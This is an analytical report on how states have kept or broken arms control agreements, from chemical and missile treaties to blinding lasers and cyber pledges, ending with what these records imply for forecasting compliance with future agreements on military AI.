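| Russia | Destroyed its declared stock, and allegedly used undeclared nerve agents and tear gas | Victims, laboratories and battlefield samples | Better compliance with limits that others can check than with bans on small, deniable acts |
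| United States | Destroyed its stock eleven years late | Its own reports | Delay if the work is expensive or unpopular at home |

As with broken alliance promises, a dataset that gives each of these states one mark for noncompliance would lose most of this information. Suppose 10% of states will secretly cheat on some new agreement. Of the states that will cheat, 20% once missed a destruction deadline and 30% once hid weapons from inspectors. Of the states that won't, 20% missed a deadline and 5% hid weapons, and no state did both. Knowing that a state missed a deadline leaves the chance that it will cheat at 10%, while knowing that it hid weapons raises the chance to 40%. If the dataset combines the two, an analyst will put the chance at 18% for every state with a mark, which is too high for the late ones and far too low for the ones that hid weapons. (The figures are invented.)

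If a new agreement set the United States a deadline for dismantling something near people who could object, the American delay would still give its partners reason to expect further delays. They could ask for interim targets and early funding, though neither would have prevented Assad's false declaration.

### How other states responded

Research published in 2022 compared breaches of the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties and found that the response depended largely on the scale of the breach and who had committed it. Other members responded to large breaches with the steps the treaty laid down, but to small ones with consultation and cooperation, whatever the text said. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and their allies were, in practice, almost immune to punishment.

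The chemical cases mostly fit the pattern. The American and Russian delays led to more reporting and new target dates. The OPCW responded to Syria's attacks with formal demands and then suspended its vote, as the convention allows, but only more than seven years after Syria joined. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council throughout, and the OPCW could act only because no state has a veto in that organization. Losing its vote did not make Assad reveal his remaining weapons. The air strikes of 2017 and 2018 were a harsher response, but the convention did not provide for them.

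Individual governments have expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions on Russia. In November 2023, Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. But the OPCW has not suspended Russia's voting rights, and in November 2026 officials from 34 countries and the European Union were still urging Russia to stop using tear gas in Ukraine, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

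There are few cases, and scale is hard to separate from motive, since the states that hid large programmes also had the most reason to resist correction. The finding about permanent members of the Security Council is easier to apply. A mild response to Russia is weak evidence that its breach was minor, because a less powerful state might have faced a much harsher response to a similar breach. Analysts estimating what a permanent member would lose by cheating on a new agreement should give little weight to penalties it could veto.

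## Case study: missile and missile defence treaties

The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow had no outside inspectorate like the OPCW. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that each side gathered its own evidence, decided for itself whether the other was complying, and took complaints to a joint commission. If the commission and the two leaders could not settle a complaint, either side could leave the treaty. Under this system, Moscow eventually tore down an illegal radar, but it kept an illegal missile and openly stopped carrying out parts of New START.

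### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty's central rule barred each side from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles or preparing a base for doing so. Each could protect one area (two until 1974) with up to 100 launchers. A state might stockpile interceptors in secret and deploy them fairly quickly, but the large radars needed to track incoming missiles took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide from satellites. Negotiators therefore restricted the radars, so that each side would have years of warning if the other was preparing a nationwide defence. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could detect an attack but not track missiles overhead. The United States also wanted the right to approve large radars for other purposes, such as tracking satellites, or at least to receive notice of them. The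 Soviet Union refused, and the treaty left such radars unrestricted.

In July 1983 American intelligence found the radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and pointing north-east. One of its buildings was 270 feet tall. According to Koch, Scheber and Guthe's study for the National Institute for Public Policy, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), construction had probably started in 1981 or 1982, and the United States has never explained why it took so long to notice.

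Former Soviet officials say the military wanted to close a gap in its early-warning network. It could have done so legally from Norilsk, in the far north, but building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. The officials say the government knew the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty, and expected the United States to find the radar and dismiss it as a technical violation.

American officials disagreed about how serious the radar violation was. Some in the Defense Department thought the site was ideal for directing interceptors, and from 1985 the Reagan administration said that the radar and other activities suggested preparations for a nationwide defence. But in 1986 the CIA concluded that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles, and three members of Congress who visited in 1987 found it badly suited to directing interceptors. Podvig and Woolf agree with the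 visitors. They add that the accusation was politically useful to President Reagan, who had just announced a plan for a nationwide American missile defence that was also incompatible with the treaty. The radar plainly violated the treaty but probably had little military value beyond early warning.

The Soviet Union made concessions slowly. It first said the radar was for tracking objects in space, though its own representatives later admitted it would do this poorly. In October 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States stopped building new radars in Greenland and Britain, which it called illegal. The United States replied that it was modernising existing radars, as the treaty allowed. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev offered to remove the equipment if the United States promised not to leave the treaty, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States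 kept demanding demolition, and in September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to it without conditions.

The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament a month later. He claimed the leadership had needed four years to discover the truth about the radar, but in 1987 he had signed an internal memorandum on how to bargain over it.

The United States never imposed a penalty specifically for the radar. In 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty, partly in response to Soviet violations in general. Washington mainly applied pressure by making further agreements depend on compliance, but it enforced this condition loosely. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance "an essential prerequisite" for future agreements, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. In 1988 his administration said the radar made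 START impossible. By 1990, after Moscow had promised to demolish it, the Bush administration was willing to sign START if the demolition was making reasonable progress. The two sides signed in July 1991. The next year Washington agreed in principle to let Russia convert what remained of the radar into a furniture factory, though satellite images suggest Russia eventually demolished everything.

Koch and colleagues attribute Moscow's decision to demolish the radar mostly to American firmness and the rest to Gorbachev's rise to power. But the United States had demanded demolition for years, so the demand alone cannot explain why Moscow agreed in 1989. By then Gorbachev wanted START, better relations with the West and more control over his military, and keeping the radar put all of these at risk. Still, he would have had little reason to demolish it if the United States had stopped objecting.

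### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The INF Treaty's ban covered both nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles, but each side could still build similar missiles for ships and aircraft. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed every missile and launcher the treaty covered. Inspectors visited bases, storage centres and elimination sites, and kept a permanent watch outside one assembly plant in each country. The two sides had some early disputes, including one over Soviet SS-23 missiles sent to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, but Ford reports that they resolved them all.

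Inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. By 2004 Russia was openly saying it wanted to end or change the treaty. The United States believes that Russia began secretly developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, around the same time.

The evidence was much harder to explain than a satellite photograph of a radar. American officials said that Russia had tested the missile to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher, then to shorter ranges from the mobile launcher it would use in service. A long-range test from a fixed launcher was legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, but Russia could not then put the same missile on a mobile launcher on land. The accusation therefore depended on showing that both sets of tests used the same missile, which Russia apparently denied. Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence. The United States showed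 the evidence to some NATO allies, who agreed with its conclusion, but never to Russia or the public.

The United States also revealed its case slowly. It raised the matter privately in May 2013 and publicly in 2014, but the treaty's joint commission did not formally discuss it until late 2016. Washington did not name the missile until late 2017 or publicly describe the forbidden tests until November 2018. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, by contrast, both governments could see the building they were arguing about.

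Russia in return accused the United States of breaking the treaty with the intermediate-range missiles it used as targets in missile defence tests, its armed drones, and its land-based missile defence launchers, which were of a type that the US Navy used to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia had raised some of these complaints as early as 2000 or 2001, so it did not invent them all to deflect attention from the 9M729. The United States denied that any of these programmes broke the treaty, but it never satisfied Russia about the launchers.

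This violation was more serious than the radar one because Russia finished the missile and deployed several battalions of it. The Obama administration asked Russia to admit the breach and correct it. In 2015 officials were considering economic and military measures, but they took none publicly. The Trump administration decided to develop a sea-launched nuclear missile, partly in response. In December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach, a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend or end the treaty. The INF Treaty ended the following August.

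Leaving the INF Treaty freed the United States from a ban that Russia was ignoring, but it removed no Russian missiles and made the 9M729 legal. Iklé had warned about responses like this that leave the violator no worse off. The United States also had little else to offer or withhold. Gorbachev had wanted more treaties in the 1980s, but by the 2010s Russia doubted the value of this one, and after 2017 the American president did too.

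### The missile with the red box

Some breaches never enter the record because the other side chooses not to complain. START, in force from 1994 to 2009, barred both sides from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile. A state could not evade this rule by renaming the missile, because a new type had to differ substantially from the old one.

In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The two missiles were essentially identical. To tell them apart, the joint commission agreed that Russia would mark the new launchers, for instance with paint, and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container.

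Podvig and Woolf write that the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States apparently chose for political reasons not to pursue the issue, and it reported that Russia was complying with START. The American record therefore lists a radar of doubtful military value as a serious violation but omits a missile that mattered much more.

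### New START

Inspections under New START, the successor to START, stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reasons given were British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Neither was an American breach of New START.

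Putin announced the suspension, but it was much harder to tell whether Russia was still keeping to the limits on weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". A small excess would hardly affect the balance between two arsenals of this size. The loss of information mattered more, because inspections and regular data would have given American officials a better chance of determining whether Russia was complying.

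American countermeasures did not persuade Russia to resume participating in New START. Russia's foreign ministry said that Moscow had voluntarily kept to the treaty's main limits and that the United States had announced it was ready to do the same. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired on 5 February without an American response.

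Russia then promised to match American restraint (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). Six days later a senior American official, Christopher Yeaw, denied that any informal agreement existed, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The Shenzhen summit in November ended with a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks, but with no timetable for it and no announcement of arms control talks (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

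Even if nobody reports that Russia has exceeded the old limits, that will be weak evidence that it would keep to new ones. Russia's promise to observe the old limits depends on what the United States does, Russia can drop it at any time, and no inspector can check how many warheads a missile carries.

### One state, many obligations

Moscow's compliance varied between obligations, sometimes in the same years and under the same leader. The table compares some of its main commitments. The entries in the military gain column are rough judgements.

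| Obligation | Could others see a breach? | Inspectors on site? | Likely military gain | What Moscow did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test nuclear weapons only underground (1963) | Yes | No | Low | Largely complied, but some underground tests leaked radioactive material |
| Have no biological weapons (1972) | Rarely | No | High, in the Soviet military's view | Broke the ban from the start |
| Build no early-warning radars inland (1972) | Yes | No | Low | Built one, then dismantled it |
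| Destroy intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Yes | Yes | High | Complied |
| Build no new ones, after 2001 | Partly | No | High | Built the 9M729, according to the United States |
| Limit long-range nuclear weapons (START, and New START until 2023) | Yes | Yes, until 2020 | High | Complied, according to the United States |
| Exchange New START data | Yes | Not applicable | Low | Openly stopped in 2023 |

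As Iklé would have expected, visibility alone did not prevent violations. The Soviet Union built the radar expecting the United States to see it, and Russia announced that it was suspending New START.

The presence of inspectors fits the pattern better. Moscow carried out the obligations that foreign inspectors were checking, while its two most serious secret programmes, germ weapons and the 9M729 missile, went ahead without inspectors. From 1988 to 1991, under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors while Biopreparat secretly continued its germ weapons work. The same government did both at the same time, so a general Soviet tendency to cheat or comply cannot explain the difference.

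However, states find it easiest to admit inspectors when they have already decided to give up a weapon, so inspection may be partly a sign of willingness to comply. The INF Treaty offers a limited test of whether inspection itself improves compliance, because the ban stayed the same after the inspectors left. Within a few years Russia was working on a forbidden missile, the 9M729. But by then it also wanted to be rid of the treaty, and Podvig and Woolf point out that negotiators had designed the inspections to confirm the destruction of old missiles, not to measure new ones. Inspectors might have missed the 9M729 even if they had stayed.

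Military value explains the biological weapons and the 9M729 better than it explains the radar violation, which seems to have been mostly a way to save money and trouble. A change of leader also mattered, since Gorbachev's predecessors would probably have kept the radar. But Gorbachev did not end the biological weapons programme, and Russia under Putin kept to the New START limits for years while developing the 9M729.

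In 1987, an analyst could have concluded from the Krasnoyarsk radar that Moscow would cheat on every agreement. That would have been right about biological weapons but wrong about the INF missiles, which Moscow destroyed. American officials also thought in the 1980s that the Soviet Union might be exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, set by a treaty not yet in force. Ford writes that joint experiments later showed it had not been cheating.

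A good record could be just as misleading. By 2001 Moscow had carried out the INF Treaty for more than a decade and resolved the disputes about it, yet in 2008 Russia was flight-testing the 9M729 missile. Past compliance did not predict future compliance even with the same treaty once inspections had ended and Russia no longer wanted the treaty.

### Krasnoyarsk, Germany, Iraq and North Korea

Koch and colleagues compared the radar with three other cases: Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's nuclear programme. They asked the same twelve questions about each case, including what the violator hoped to gain, whether it had joined the agreement willingly, and how others responded.

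The Versailles treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied inspectors were allowed to go anywhere at any time, but a German liaison committee obstructed them and usually gave advance warning of surprise visits. The army kept its forbidden general staff under another name. The arms firm Krupp designed tanks and called them tractors, and almost 1,000 German airmen, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union.

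Britain and France got Germany to partly comply in the early 1920s by threatening to occupy its territory. They later lost interest, and the inspectors left in 1927 with several problems unresolved. Hitler openly rejected the limits in March 1935. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35% the size of Britain's.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to declare and surrender its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its first declaration, in April 1991, falsely denied that it had biological or nuclear programmes. Soon after the war it also secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, which broke the rule that inspectors must supervise their destruction. Iraq had then largely met its main obligation, but it could not prove this to the United States and Britain. They had learned to distrust its denials, and they invaded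 in 2003. An accurate record of past violations can therefore mislead an analyst about a state's present conduct.

Koch and colleagues conclude from these cases that authoritarian governments are more prone to noncompliance than democracies, because they are secretive and unaccountable and have little respect for law. They also think that governments are more likely to break agreements imposed on them. They attribute Germany's violations, which began under the democratic Weimar Republic, to the widespread belief that the Treaty of Versailles was illegitimate. But the Allies also imposed disarmament on Germany and Japan after 1945, and it worked. Koch and colleagues attribute this to the completeness of the defeat, which may be right, but they have very few cases to test it on.

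The most important factor may be which side cares more. In Germany, Iraq and North Korea, the violator generally had more at stake than the states trying to enforce the agreement. This explanation is plausible, but the assessment of each side's determination is based partly on how the dispute turned out, and a forecaster would have to estimate it beforehand.

They also argue that bilateral agreements are easier to enforce than those with many members, because Krasnoyarsk was the only purely bilateral case and the only success. But the INF Treaty, which had also begun as a bilateral agreement, collapsed a year after the study appeared, with the violation uncorrected.

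All four cases involve violations, so they cannot show which governments are most likely to commit one. Suppose authoritarian governments make 60 demanding agreements and democracies make 20, and both break 20% of them. There will be 12 authoritarian violators and four democratic ones. A researcher who studies only the violations will find that three-quarters of the violators are authoritarian, although both kinds of government were equally likely to cheat. (The figures are invented.)

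Koch and colleagues acknowledge that critics might call their cases "a skewed sample", but reply that arms control agreements nobody has violated are rare. However, a treaty can have one violator and many members that comply, and a researcher needs both groups to work out how often each kind of government cheats. Leeds's study of alliances included promises that states kept, and it also found non-democracies less reliable. The claim about authoritarian governments may therefore be true, but Leeds's evidence supports it better than these four cases do.

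The sample is more useful for studying how to bring a violator back into compliance, because attempts to do so had varied results. Threats of occupation briefly brought Germany back into compliance. American and British air strikes in 1998 made Iraq less cooperative, while the threat of invasion in 2002 made it more cooperative, though not enough to prevent the war. Only the Soviet Union corrected its violation fully and peacefully, when its leader wanted a new treaty more than the radar.

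## Comparison: how states kept earlier agreements on new technologies

Most of the weapons in the cases so far were familiar by the time states agreed to limit them. Testing the claim about new technologies requires agreements that states made before they knew what a technology could do. Four examples are the 1899 Hague declaration on gas projectiles, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, and the 2015 understanding between the United States and China against commercial cyber theft.

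One clear exception among the four chosen cases would disprove the claim that states with good records always keep agreements on new technologies. But even if all four cases fit some other rule, that would not establish the rule, because another four might not fit it.

### Gas projectiles

In July 1899, nearly sixteen years before the first large gas attack, governments meeting at The Hague promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* did not forbid making or storing such projectiles and provided no verification. It applied only to wars between its parties and stopped applying if a non-party joined the fighting. The United States never joined the declaration. The Dutch government treaty database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* shows that Germany,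 France and Russia ratified it in 1900 and that Britain joined in 1907.

In 1899, these states had hardly any arms control record. By early 1915, however, Germany had invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Prussia had guaranteed by treaty in 1839, and Britain had gone to war over the invasion. An analyst relying on this evidence would have expected Germany to use gas and Britain to refrain.

Germany released chlorine near Ypres on 22 April 1915. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) points out that the 1899 Hague declaration against gas projectiles technically allowed the attack, because the gas came from cylinders. Germany's opponents argued that a separate Hague rule against poison covered gas. Five months later, Britain also released chlorine from cylinders, at Loos.

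The loophole affected how the armies first used gas, but it does not explain why they used it. By 1916 France and Germany were both firing shells filled with lethal gas, which the declaration plainly forbade. The declaration had lapsed by April 1917, when the United States entered the war. Germany introduced mustard gas that July, so the most notorious gas shells of the war did not violate it.

The military value of gas best explains why Germany, and then Britain and France, used it. Lamberth and Scharre write that nobody knew before the war how useful gas would be, and that Germany turned to it in search of a weapon that could win. Difficulty of detection explains little, since soldiers could see and smell the gas. Germany's record would have helped to predict which side would start, but nobody could have predicted from the British and French records that those countries would soon follow.

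### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, and it came into force in August 1923. It limited each navy's total tonnage of battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, cruisers to 10,000. Battleships were an established technology, but aircraft carriers were so new that the treaty classed all existing ones as experimental.

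This treaty required large cuts. The United States gave up 30 large warships it had built or planned, Britain 23 and Japan 17. But the treaty had no inspectors, and each government reported the size of its own ships.

In 1922 the parties' records would have favoured Japan over Italy. Japan had honoured its alliance with Britain by entering the First World War, while Italy had left its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary and fought on the other side. In the event, both countries built ships that were too heavy, and so did the United States. Downs and colleagues give these examples:

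| Ship | Country | Reported excess | Did the treaty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, aircraft carriers | United States | Nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000 | Yes |
| *Atago*, cruiser | Japan | 20% over its announced size | Yes |
| *Gorizia*, cruiser | Italy | 20% over its announced size | Yes |
| *Yamato*, battleship | Japan | 95% over its announced size, with 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch | No |

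Japan did not violate the Washington Naval Treaty by building the battleship *Yamato*. It gave formal notice in December 1934 that it was leaving, as the treaty allowed, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936. Japan laid the ship down in November 1937.

Even without the *Yamato*, Japan's record was poor. The political scientist Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues quote, concluded that Japan "broke the rules seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely". One dispute was over Japan's promise not to fortify certain Pacific islands. Violations of that promise were harder to judge because the treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification". Japan also had a cruiser that weighed a fifth more than its government said, which that ambiguity does not excuse.

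It is less clear whether the United States complied. It relied on a clause that let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines, although the ships in question were unfinished battlecruisers that it was converting into carriers. Britain stayed within the rules but used a loophole. The treaty did not count reserve boiler water toward a ship's weight, so British designers used that water to help protect two new battleships against torpedoes.

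Compliance got worse in the 1930s. In 1934, Italy began building battleships of more than 40,000 tons and reported that they were within the 35,000-ton limit. In 1935 and 1936, France began building more battleship tonnage than the treaty allowed. When Britain objected, France replied that Britain had itself undermined the Treaty of Versailles by agreeing to let Germany rebuild its navy.

Detectability explains much of the pattern. For most of the treaty's life, the parties kept to the limits on the number of large ships, which foreign navies could count, but several cheated on weight, which foreign navies could not measure. According to Kaufman, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. Worsening relations better explain why the treaty ended. Many Japanese naval officers had always resented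 Japan's lower limit, and their influence grew as Japan expanded into China and its relations with the United States and Britain deteriorated.

Japan's conduct under the treaty shows that a good record does not guarantee compliance with limits on weapons. Japan had been a dependable ally, but fighting beside Britain had served its interests in a way that accepting a smaller navy did not.

### Blinding lasers

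Governments adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes the negotiations from inside the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for the ban. The protocol forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons or disable optical equipment, even if the lasers sometimes blind people by accident.

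Ten states also wanted the protocol to ban the production of blinding lasers. Four states objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The protocol therefore still allows states to develop and stockpile these weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that it has no provisions for inspections or sanctions.

The negotiators closed a loophole like the one in the gas declaration. The French delegation understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", a reading that would have exempted any blinding laser with a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, the final text covers weapons designed to blind as "one of their combat functions".

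The records available in 1995 were discouraging. Russia had recently admitted that the Soviet Union had run an illegal germ weapons programme, and China's export promises had proved unreliable. A US government publication had mentioned reports that Soviet forces used lasers against people in Afghanistan, according to Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters*. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind someone a kilometre away. In January, the United States had been the only country to oppose a protocol outright.

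The American position changed within months. Human Rights Watch published details of the weapons programmes, and 51 members of Congress called for a ban. On 1 September the Defense Department said it supported one. In *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Arkin calls this a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy. In October the department told the Army to cancel the rifle-mounted laser. The weapon's official purpose was to disable optical equipment, which the protocol allows, so the United States arguably gave up more than the protocol required. Norinco also appears to have withdrawn its laser from sale.

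No use of a banned laser in war seems to have been confirmed since then, and Lamberth and Scharre judge the ban a success so far. In 2018 Ukraine said that devices used by Russian-backed forces had seriously damaged the eyes of at least six of its servicemen since 2016, but independent investigators had not confirmed the cause. The Washington Free Beacon reported that a Chinese military newspaper had described the army "updating its home-made blinding laser weapons", in apparent violation of the protocol. China has been a party since 1998, but the protocol does not forbid it to own such weapons, so the newspaper's report does not prove a violation.

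Other incidents fall outside the ban. A Chinese coast guard ship used a laser against a Philippine vessel in February 2023, and Chinese forces have aimed lasers at American and Australian aircraft since at least 2018, according to the maritime monitoring project SeaLight. A Russian spy ship aimed lasers at British pilots in November 2025, according to Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like*. The protocol allows devices that only dazzle people temporarily, and its negotiators intended it for armed conflicts, although Austria had proposed applying it in peacetime.

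The low military value of blinding lasers probably best explains the good record. States gave up permanent blinding but kept lasers that could dazzle a pilot or destroy a sensor, which are more useful to most armies. The ban therefore required fairly little change, although the American and Chinese weapons it affected were close to production or already on the market. The protocol is a counterexample to the common claims that states with bad records will break any new agreement and that no arms agreement can work without inspectors.

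### Commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its companies compete. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. The understanding was political and not legally binding, so keeping it is a matter of adherence rather than legal compliance. It set up regular talks between ministers but no verification.

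American officials had strong reasons to doubt China. In May 2014 the Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China had denied the accusation. China's wider record was mixed. Under American pressure, it had kept its promises on nuclear exports better than its promises on missiles.

The early results were better than that record suggested. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that breaches by groups it believed were based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. In February 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence told Congress that Chinese hacking continued, but at a much lower volume than before the understanding.

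The decline has several explanations. In April 2015 Obama had created powers to impose sanctions for hacking, and shortly before Xi's visit his officials were considering using them against Chinese companies. China may have made the promise, and then kept it for a while, to avoid sanctions. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. It also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to steal secrets for private clients.

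The hackers may also have become harder to catch. Much of the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers many analysts consider more skilled. As a hypothetical example, if defenders once detected half of all intrusions and now detect one in twenty, the number detected would fall by 90% even if the number of intrusions stayed the same. Some of the observed fall was probably real, but nobody can say how much.

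American officials later accused China of going back on its promise. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men who it said had worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal data from companies in at least a dozen countries. The Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating facts and said China had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets.

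The trade war that began in 2018 might have made China less willing to limit its hacking, or the United States readier to accuse it. However, the indictment dated the start of one hacking campaign to 2014. If that date is right, some of the theft continued through the period of apparent improvement, and worsening relations cannot explain all of it.

The understanding's wording makes it hard to judge whether either side has complied. China has also complained about American hacking, including reports in 2014 that the National Security Agency had broken into the Chinese company Huawei's networks. The United States says that it spies for national security and does not pass secrets to its companies. If so, the understanding permits such operations. But a stolen engine design could help both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer, and outsiders rarely learn who received it.

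American pressure and changes within China explain the fall better than the understanding alone does. The fall most likely did not last because the secrets were valuable and there was little chance of proving who had ordered a theft, and why. An analyst who relied on China's record would have been right to expect only partial adherence, but could have made the same forecast from the weak terms and the large potential gains.

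### Why restraints succeed or fail

Lamberth and Scharre looked at a much wider range of cases, from papal bans on the crossbow to modern missile treaties, in search of lessons for military AI. They conclude that success depends on how much states want a restraint and how feasible it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horror or the instability it causes, and they usually give military value more weight. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but states have accepted a ban only on chemical weapons, which are less useful to them.

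Arms control is more feasible when the rules are clear, states can comply and check on others, and few countries have to take part. Complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, for example, Germany and Britain both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London because of a navigation error, which neither government's compliance record could have predicted. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

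Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status makes little difference. They put more weight on reciprocity, the fear that an opponent will respond in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Britain's use of gas after Ypres fits this finding. One party's breach can change how all the others behave, so a forecaster needs to consider the most likely violator as well as the state in question.

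Negotiators also often guess wrongly about how a new weapon will develop. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew on board before sinking it. Germany at first tried to comply, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. A state may join such an agreement in good faith and break it once compliance proves dangerous. One way to avoid this is to ban a purpose instead of a technical feature, as the laser protocol does. But the gas declaration and the cyber understanding also referred to purpose, and both left room for excuses.

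The survey relies on historical examples, not a statistical test, so its conclusions have some of the same limits as the four cases here. Its standard of success can also be generous. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban on biological weapons as a success, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent their use in war but much harder to defend if it is to stop states from having them, given the size of the Soviet programme.

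They do not list a state's own compliance record as a factor. They argue that one agreement can lead to another, as the ban on landmines probably helped produce the ban on cluster munitions, but this concerns whether states will make an agreement, not whether a particular state will keep it. Their emphasis on military value fits the gas and laser cases better than the parties' records do. It would have helped a forecaster much less in 1899, when nobody knew how useful gas would be in battle.

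## Expert analysis: what the record implies for agreements on AI

No binding treaty limits advanced AI, so no state has a record of keeping or breaking one. (The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but concerns human rights and democracy and does not cover national defence.) To forecast a state's conduct under such a treaty, analysts have to rely on its conduct in other fields, the proposed terms and a few recent promises.

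### Talks and pledges in late 2026

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Two years later, in Shenzhen, Xi and President Trump agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is the American account, and neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

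A clean record under either promise will be almost worthless as evidence. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival probably couldn't see whether a state was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command and control. If one of the two governments let software make nuclear decisions, the other would be unlikely to find out, so ten years without an accusation should barely change anybody's forecast.

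Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed, at their September summit in Washington, to set up a channel for warning each other of AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could eventually produce some useful evidence, because if a serious accident became public by another route, outsiders could ask whether the government responsible had used the channel. Meanwhile, the rivalry continues. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

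In Geneva, the 128 members of the convention that includes the blinding laser protocol agreed on 21 November to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most members wanted a binding agreement, that the United States and Russia were reluctant, and that some countries objected to the word "negotiate". Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The result may be a political document, which states could fail to adhere to but could not violate.

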